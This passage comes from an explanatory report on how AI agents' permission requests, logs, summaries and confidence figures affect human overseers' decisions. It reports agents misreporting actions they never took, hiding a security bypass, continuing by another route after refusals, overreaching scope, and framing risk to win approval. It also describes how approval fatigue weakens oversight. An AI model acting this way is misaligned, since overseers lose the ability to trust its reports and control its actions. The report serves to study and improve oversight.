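| 0.2% to 0.1% | 50% | 0.1 points | 1,000 | 0.5 minutes |

"Halves the failure rate" describes all three precautions, although the first is well worth taking, the second breaks even and the third wastes time.

People respond more strongly to a relative risk reduction than to the two risks or the absolute difference between them. Benda and colleagues collected 17 findings on what people intended to do. The relative figure had more effect in 14 of them, and the other three showed no significant difference. The reviewers grade this evidence as strong. They give the same grade to the evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective, though that evidence rests on only two findings.

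The number needed to treat had less effect on intentions than most other formats in six of seven findings. It is therefore a poor way to persuade people, but it makes it easy for an overseer to compare the time spent on precautions with the time lost to a failure. In the last row of the table, preventing one 500-minute failure would take 1,000 precautions of 5 minutes each, or 5,000 minutes.

The way absolute figures are presented can also make a difference seem smaller or larger. Benda and colleagues report moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read that a drug adds 3 cases per 100 to an existing 10 than when they read "13 in 100" beside "10 in 100". An agent seeking approval for a faster but riskier plan could therefore make it seem more acceptable by reporting only the increase in risk.

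The safest report gives both risks with the same denominator: "This precaution reduces failures from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." The companion article, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), finds strong evidence that people do calculations involving differences more easily in this format than when the risks are written as "1 in 500" and "1 in 1,000". Designers of patient decision aids already favour absolute figures. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy* found absolute figures in 157 of 198 aids and relative figures in only two.

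### "98% safe" and "2% fail"

An agent can describe the same action as "98% safe" (a *gain frame*) or as having a "2% chance of failure" (a *loss frame*). Ancker and colleagues report strong evidence that people think success is more likely when they read the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. All 11 findings agreed. The evidence that a loss frame makes harm seem more likely is moderate, with four of eight findings showing this effect and the other four showing none.

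Framing also changes what people say they will do. The reviewers found strong evidence that people are more willing to choose a treatment when they read how many patients survive rather than how many die. People are also less willing to accept a treatment when they read how many patients have side effects rather than how many don't. Each conclusion rests on only a few findings, and evidence on actual behaviour is insufficient.

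A newer paper, *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), found that negative framing made side effects seem more likely in three of four hypothetical cases. Side effects also seemed more likely when their risks were given as frequencies rather than percentages, which conflicts with the review's conclusion that the two formats have the same effect. However, the paper's answer scale allowed only whole percentages, and two of the risks were 0.1% or less.

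The effect can reverse when a report describes an improvement. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that a treatment is more attractive when people are told it "reduces the chance of death from 10% to 5%" than when they are told it "increases the chance of survival from 90% to 95%". One likely reason is that halving a risk seems like a bigger change than raising a survival rate by about a twentieth. A developer who wants to make both an agent and its new safeguard look good could therefore report that the agent is "98% safe" and that the safeguard "cuts failures from 2% to 1%".

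The loss frame is easier to use for an overseer with a 1% threshold. Actions that are "98% safe" and "99.6% safe" look almost alike, but their failure risks of 2% and 0.4% differ fivefold and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If overseers react as patients do, the loss frame will also make them somewhat more cautious about every action, including the safe ones. A report can state both frames, as in "2 in 100 fail and 98 succeed", but only 10 of the 198 patient decision aids did so. Mixing the frames is the worst choice, because an overseer who sees "97% safe" for the agent's preferred plan and "2% chance of failure" for the alternative may choose the agent's plan, even though its 3% risk is higher.

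## Permission requests and action logs from AI agents

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge one answer or alarm at a time. Someone who oversees an AI agent has to judge a whole job, which may take dozens or hundreds of steps. Before some actions, the agent sends a *permission request*. While it works, it adds each step to a log, often with its reasoning and screenshots. When it finishes, it writes a summary.

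The overseer has to divide their attention among all the requests, and some of the actions can't be undone. They may also have to find an error before they can judge it. Suppose an agent books a trip in 60 steps and picks the wrong month in step 12. It may carry out every later step correctly, and its summary will truthfully report a confirmed booking.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

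The approval rate alone can't show whether users review permission requests carefully. If only 3% of requests deserve a refusal, a perfect overseer would approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they want to change it.

A test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a practice environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks like fatigue, and it resembles the cry wolf effect, since nearly all the earlier requests were presumably harmless. But testers who click quickly may also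 be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would account for some of the decline.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks actions it rates as risky and lets the others run. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or dangerous, would have scored just as well. The classifier evidently doesn't block that much in normal use, because at one company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions included a block.

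According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

### Approving every action, a few actions, or by rule

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants lived in the United States, did not work in software, and took about 11 minutes on average to complete the whole study. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which it attempted 18 actions. Eleven of these were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

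One group decided on every action. For the second group, a language model had screened the actions. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| How the assistant got permission | Overreaching actions allowed | Requests per person | Time per person |
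|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decided on every action | 96 of 238 (40%) | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model screened actions first | 142 of 308 (46%) | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules | 148 of 245 (60%) | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The first group allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were not approving blindly, and they did far better than Anthropic's testers. Any of several differences could explain the gap. The first group reviewed only 18 requests, written in everyday language ("Post publicly that you're going traveling"), and supervising the assistant was their whole task. The testers came across a dangerous command in the middle of other work.

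Because of screening, participants in the second group saw eight fewer permission requests than the first group. Seven of their ten requests concerned an overreaching action, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, so a request in the second group was a much stronger sign of trouble. These participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fitted what the user had asked for, but they refused no more of the overreaching actions than the first group did.

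Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreaching actions came to them as requests. They approved 133 of these (67%), and "allow" rules let through only 15 more. If this group had approved requests at the first group's rate of 40%, about 95 of the 245 actions would have gone ahead, or 39%, almost the same as with no rules. The extra overreach therefore came from participants approving a larger share of requests.

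Why they were so willing to approve is unclear. People who chose "never" saw no requests of that kind, so the more permissive participants answered them, but this can explain only part of the result. Of the 35 participants, 31 chose "ask" for sending and publishing, and 15 of those 31 approved a public post about the user's travels. Even if the other four would all have refused, 43% of the group would have approved it, twice the 21% in the first group. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and the ratings did not differ reliably between them.

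The difference between the first and third groups is statistically significant, but the difference between the second and third is not after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited more than half of the third group later, without random assignment, although the participants from the first round show the same pattern. The participants' decisions had no real consequences, and the study counts an action as "overreach" if the user had not asked for it, even though they might not object. For example, 88% of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider helpful.

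### What practitioners want to know first

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and the table shows what they said would change their decision.

| Feature of the request | Effect on willingness to approve | Share who said so |
|---|---|---|
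| The agent will only read, not change anything | More willing | 98% |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | More willing | 82% |
| The scope of access has clear limits | More willing | 81% |
| The agent will delete files | Less willing | 69% |
| The action doesn't fit the task | Less willing | 67% |

Most of these concern how much damage the action could do, and the last concerns whether the user wanted it. None is a probability of failure. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action, for example from a backup, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests include this information.

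The c/L threshold shows why it matters. Suppose there is a 3% chance that someone still needs the files an agent wants to delete, and a check takes 5 minutes. If a backup limits the loss from a mistake to 20 minutes, checking is worthwhile only above a 25% risk, so the overseer should approve. Without a backup, a mistake might waste 500 minutes, which brings back the earlier threshold of 1%, and they should check. A request that gave only the 3% would leave out the fact that decides the matter. (A backup helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the backup expires.)

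Limiting an agent's access doesn't ensure that its actions fit the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also made unwanted changes to others.

People also differ in how much of a request they read. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. About a third look at the file named in the request and a quarter at the command or title, so a warning further down may go unread. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are, since few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

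A denial can also be ambiguous, because a yes-or-no request doesn't let overseers say whether they object to one command or to its whole purpose. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

### Wording and risk level in a request

No published experiment seems to vary only the wording of the risk in a permission request, or only the stated level of risk. Yan used the same descriptions in every group and suggests varying the wording in future work. So nobody knows whether overseers would make better decisions after reading "3 in 100 deletions like this one remove a file that someone needs" than after "This may remove files that someone needs". The research on words, numbers and framing applies to these requests only by analogy.

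*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has the design closest to this report's question. In it, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's actions, using four different approval screens. Two of the screens contain identical facts about the action, the policy and what the agent did earlier, so any difference in decisions between them must come from how the facts are organised. One lists the earlier actions in chronological order, while the other organises the facts around the actions' combined effect. Showing the combined effect could matter when no single step looks wrong. For instance, an agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to an outsider.

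A test of wording could work the same way, changing one phrase and keeping everything else constant. It should count refusals of harmless actions as well as harmful ones. It should also run long enough for reviewers to tire, since someone who heeds a phrase at the fifth request may ignore it by the fiftieth.

Developers can't always rely on an agent to add "You did not ask for this" to a permission request when it applies. An agent that overreaches may have misunderstood the task, and it will then wrongly report that the action fits. Ordinary software can check some other facts without relying on the agent's judgement, such as which files a command would delete and whether a backup exists.

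### Errors in a long log

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work from its log. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. Its log lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots alongside. Each of three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

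In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in one of the nine finished attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of the ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of the twelve to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

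In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log, and reading it carefully would not have revealed the error.

Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Some noticed a problem but carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway.

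### Shorter displays and false confidence

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged finished answers and could also open the full log. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

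| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The specification display did best, but participants took longest with it and opened the full log more often. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

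Half of the participants defended at least one wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows the steps but not how the agent carried them out. For example, if an agent visits the right website, its flowchart looks the same whether it reads the right price or the wrong one.

In the third study, 12 new participants compared the original log with a redesign that kept the full log and added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Readers can calculate from the published averages how many answers of each kind participants judged correctly.

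| | Original log | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but only because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of errors with both displays, and caught them about 40 seconds faster with the new one, although with so few cases this difference could be due to chance.

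The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original log, people who accepted a right answer were on average 1.4 points more confident than people who accepted a wrong one. With the new display, that difference disappeared, so asking people how sure they were would no longer have helped a manager find missed errors. These averages come from small numbers, including 11 missed errors per display, and the rise in confidence after a missed error is only just statistically significant.

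The ticks may explain this, because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if that was false. A reader could easily mistake the green ticks for the result of an independent check, when they only repeated the agent's own account. An automatic version of the display could have the same fault unless something other than the agent verified each requirement.

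### When the checks pass

Programmers often rely on a similar signal, the automated tests that new code has to pass. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

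Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The share ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but confidence hardly varied. On a five-point scale, it averaged between 4.2 and 4.3 when participants fixed the defect and between 3.9 and 4.1 when they missed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.1 for fixed defects and 3.5 for missed ones.

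In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests, but in only 40 did they look into a risk specific to the task. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence of the program's defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant.

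A report that the tests passed looks the same whether those tests cover nearly every requirement or almost none. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems show which requirements remain untested. A message such as "Tests passed. None of them includes a refund" would point the overseer to the billing error, though the study did not test one like it.

Visible failures made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed the tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast alertness fades. If the pattern holds, overseers are least prepared for an error after the agent has been doing well.

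### Closing summaries

An overseer who has no time for the log may read only the closing summary, which can repeat the agent's mistakes or add new ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out a task. Of the 6,623 failures they found, 10.3% involved an agent that reported actions it had never taken. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files but had left one of them unchanged. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often summaries are false. Users can also complain only about the false reports they discover.

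Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. The failures they considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. For example, an agent that bypasses a security control may still finish the job normally, and its summary might not mention the bypass.

More detailed records help only partly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted a permanent record of what an agent had done, but 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of its reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. A log still helps people find out what went wrong once they have noticed a problem. To help them notice it, the summary needs evidence from outside the agent's own account, such as a list of changed files produced by ordinary software. In the pizza order, a picture of the cart next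 to "three items added" would have let the participant see that it held only two.

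## What happens when the reported confidence is wrong

An agent can misreport how likely it was to succeed, as well as what it did. An agent's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent takes five routine actions, of which four succeed, and five unusual ones, of which one succeeds. The table shows three ways the agent could have reported its chance of success.

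| Reported for routine actions | Reported for unusual actions | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The third column gives the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort the cases into groups with similar reported confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the cases:

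ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy − confidence|.

For the last row this is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.65| = 0.30.

The agent in the second row has a perfect ECE but doesn't help the overseer choose which actions to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any system that always reports its overall accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared error, penalises this failure as well as miscalibration. The agent in the third row is overconfident, but it still reports higher confidence for routine actions than for unusual ones.

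ECE can also look excellent when failures are rare. If an agent reports a 0.4% risk for every action and 3% fail, its ECE is only 0.026. But an overseer who checks only actions with a reported risk above 1% would accept everything. If a check takes 5 minutes and a failure loses 500, as in the earlier example, the overseer would lose 10 more minutes per action on average than by checking every action.

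A better format doesn't fix a wrong confidence estimate, because it can convey only the information in the report. It may even make things worse. If the same agent reported "a small chance of failure", some overseers would take that to mean more than 1% and check, but if it reported "4 in 1,000", everyone who understood the figure would accept.

### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer with a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and then answered again. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

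The researchers called the AI's confidence well calibrated when it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated when it was low on a right answer or high on a wrong one. Confidence was well calibrated on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven and moderate on five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

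This definition is much stricter than the usual one. A calibrated system that reports 80% confidence is still wrong 20% of the time, whereas these "calibrated" labels were always high on right answers and low on wrong ones. Calibrating a real system would therefore probably produce a much smaller gain than the 18-point difference found here. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions and came in a fixed order, so their difficulty may have contributed to the difference.

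The experiment does show how readily people follow a confidence label. Everyone saw both kinds of label mixed together, and only eight of the 15 high or low labels matched the correctness of the answer. The table gives the study's odds-based measures of two mistakes. A value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

| Mistake | AI highly confident | AI slightly confident |
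|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right | 0.53 | 5.96 |

Participants also rated the advice as more useful when the AI was highly confident (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was slightly confident (1.87). Whether the label matched the answer made much less difference, with ratings of 2.21 and 2.09.

### Warning people about an overconfident AI

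Errors in real systems' confidence are often more regular, with confidence generally too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people, who judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs without learning the answers, then judged 30 more.

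In a second experiment, another 126 people got extra help during practice. They read whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, learned after each photograph whether they had been right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end.

| Stated confidence | Extra help | Noticed the miscalibration | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 12 of 42 | 40% | 6.5 points |
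| 70% | No | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 11 of 42 | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32 of 42 | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 31 of 42 | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought the AI's confidence was about right. They never learned which answers were correct, so they had little way to tell otherwise. An overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong advice, and an underconfident one led them to reject more good advice. Both roughly halved the benefit of having an AI.

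With help, about three-quarters of people noticed that the AI's reported confidence was wrong, but their decisions did not improve. People with the overconfident AI became so wary that they adopted its advice less often than people with the calibrated AI, although the two AIs were equally accurate. People who knew that their AI was underconfident barely relied on it more, although they had reason to. In both groups, trust in the AI's answers fell along with trust in its confidence.

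The wording of the warning may have contributed. It gave the example of an overconfident AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Practice would not have corrected that impression, because an AI that is right 80% of the time still gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

A developer who knows that an AI is right 70% of the time when it reports 80% confidence should display 70% instead of adding a warning to the 80%. The calibrated groups in effect saw corrected figures like this, and they gained the most.

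### Learning to correct the number

People can learn to correct for inaccurate confidence themselves if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour among moving dots. The two colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was counted as right half the time, and participants learned after each judgement whether they had been correct.

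| AI's confidence | Correct in first 10 trials | Correct in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that turns the reported confidence c into the confidence v that the reader actually places in the answer:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

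Here b is a person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its reported confidence. Both change after each outcome. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a typical newcomer treats a reported 90% as 89%, but a reported 20% as 41%. People who saw inflated confidence learned to compensate for it. People need a negative w to use reversed confidence, and 44% of those who saw it never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

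These results suggest that an overseer can cope with inflated confidence as long as higher numbers still mean better answers. But the participants had ideal conditions for learning, with immediate feedback and an AI that was wrong half the time. If 3% of an agent's actions fail, about one overseer in five will see no failures in the first 50 actions, and the others will see only a few.

### How accurate language models' confidence is

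Recent studies suggest that models' stated confidence is more useful for ranking answers than as a literal probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Brier scores to compare the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

Reported confidence can be too high or too low. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found the greatest overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. Applying the same correction to every figure is therefore risky. Lowering them all by 10 points might help on hard tasks, but it would make the figures for easy ones even more misleading.

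Agents seem to be particularly overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. So a developer has reason to ask for an estimate before the work starts, and to be wary of the confidence in a closing summary.

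*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate but was useful for ranking. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from much harder problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. When each conjecture it settled was paired with each one it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated probability in about 71% of pairs.

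Confidence expressed in words can also be wrong. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tested whether three small open models hedged more when their answers varied from one attempt to the next. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised this to between 0.55 and 0.59, and training them on suitably hedged answers raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. The score measures whether hedging matches the model's consistency, not whether the answers are correct, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would score well by calling it "certain".

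Reasoning at length before answering doesn't make a model's expressed confidence reliable. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) rated, from 0 to 1, how decisive such models sounded in their reasoning. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.83 on a set of mathematics problems, of which it got 63% right, and 0.68 on a set of expert questions, of which it got 6% right. Prompts that improve the hedging of other models mostly failed with these.

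The format can also change what a model reports. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5, the top value, meant "certain". An earlier comparison by Tao and colleagues favoured numbers over hedges, but it measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and an overconfident model can still score well on that measure. Developers who choose a format for its effect on readers should therefore also test whether it changes what the model reports.

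### When calibrated confidence isn't enough

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the overseer also has their own view of each case. A confidence score is less useful when the overseer and the AI system find the same cases hard, as in the experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, because it adds less to what the overseer already knows.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that even perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a reasonable person from making the best decisions. Suppose an agent reports a 2% failure risk for each of 1,000 routine-looking commands and a 10% risk for each of 1,000 unusual-looking ones. Its reports are calibrated because 20 of the first group and 100 of the second fail. The overseer is uneasy about most of the unusual commands because they look unusual, but is uneasy about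 a routine one only when the overseer knows something the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague is using the same server.

| Reported risk | Overseer at ease | Overseer uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 of 900 fail (0.2%) | 18 of 100 fail (18%) |
| 10% | 12 of 200 fail (6%) | 88 of 800 fail (11%) |

If a check takes 15 minutes and a failure wastes 100 minutes, checking is worthwhile above a 15% risk. The overseer should check only the 100 commands in the top right corner, which saves 300 minutes overall. But a reasonable overseer treats a higher reported risk as a stronger reason to check, so one who checks those 100 will also check the 800 below them and lose 2,900 minutes overall compared with checking nothing.

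Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence *human-aligned* if, whenever the AI and the person are both at least as confident in one group of cases as in another, the success rate in the first group is at least as high. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The agent would first ask for the overseer's view. If the overseer were uneasy about a routine command, the agent would report a risk of 18% instead of 2%.

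The conflict matters only when the threshold for checking falls between the two risks. With a 5% threshold, for example, the overseer should check both groups of commands that make them uneasy. Alignment alone isn't enough, since an AI that repeated the overseer's confidence could be perfectly aligned and add no information.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black, saw the AI's probability of red, and guessed again. Three groups of about 100 people had the same calibrated AI but saw differently selected cards. In the poorly aligned group, the software tended to show fewer red cards when the pile held more of them than the AI's probability implied. Among players whose first guess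 was the worse one, those in this group switched to the better guess less often than those in the other two groups, by at least 15 percentage points.

The cards may explain more of that gap than alignment does, because the groups started with different evidence. A fourth group allows a better comparison because its cards were selected in the same way as the poorly aligned group's. For this group, the researchers had recalibrated the AI for each level of player confidence, using data from 302 other people. This improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The recalibration had removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more thorough version might do better.

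Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn from. With four levels of personal confidence and 12 levels of AI confidence, an overseer would have to learn the best decision for 48 combinations. If the two are aligned, the overseer has to learn only four cutoffs, one for each level of personal confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) proved in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that, with alignment, the total loss from learning over T decisions can grow no faster than √(H × T × log T), where H is the number of levels of personal confidence. Without alignment, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to √(H × B × T), where B is the number of levels of AI confidence. They tested this by running a learning algorithm on data from earlier experiments, so we don't yet know whether people learn faster too.

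Another approach is to miscalibrate the AI on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerated confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, partly because people interpret probabilities poorly. This would be dangerous for an overseer with a low threshold for checking, because an exaggeration that turned a 3% failure risk into 0.5% would remove the reason to check.

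### Crossing format with calibration

No published experiment seems to have measured people's decisions across several formats with both calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) compared different displays of the same AI uncertainty (a single estimate or a distribution, and a needle or dots) and found no difference in accuracy. It didn't vary whether the uncertainty was correct.

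The chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues comes closest to testing how people respond when reported confidence is wrong. It compared four ways of showing confidence, varying whether the confidence was high or low and whether the answer was right or wrong. The effect of high confidence on perceived accuracy didn't depend significantly on the display or on whether the answer was right. When participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell more if the chatbot had shown high confidence, again with no significant difference between displays. But each participant rated a single screenshot, so they couldn't find out whether the confidence was reliable and didn't have to act on it.

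A proper test would need at least two formats, such as "90% likely to work" and "very likely to work", each with a calibrated and an overconfident version. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a way to simulate both kinds of AI. The calibrated one draws a confidence between 50% and 95% and is right with that probability. The overconfident one displays the same figure but is right less often, so the answers it marks "80%" are right about 70% of the time. This also makes the overconfident AI less accurate, so a better design would give every group the same answers and change only the stated confidence, as Li, Yang and colleagues did.

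The researchers should record hits and false alarms, and some participants should learn the outcomes so that they can try to correct for the AI system's overconfidence. The main question is whether the format that helps most when confidence is calibrated also does the most harm when confidence is inflated. Answering it requires comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single difference of the same size between two groups.

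## What patient decision aid trials show, and how far it applies to overseers

Most experiments on AI risk reports had a few dozen or a few hundred participants. Medical researchers have worked on a much larger scale in trials of *patient decision aids*, which are leaflets, videos or websites for people choosing between medical options. An aid explains the decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. For someone with a worn-out knee, it might compare surgery with exercise, give the chance of complications, and ask how much a long recovery would bother them.

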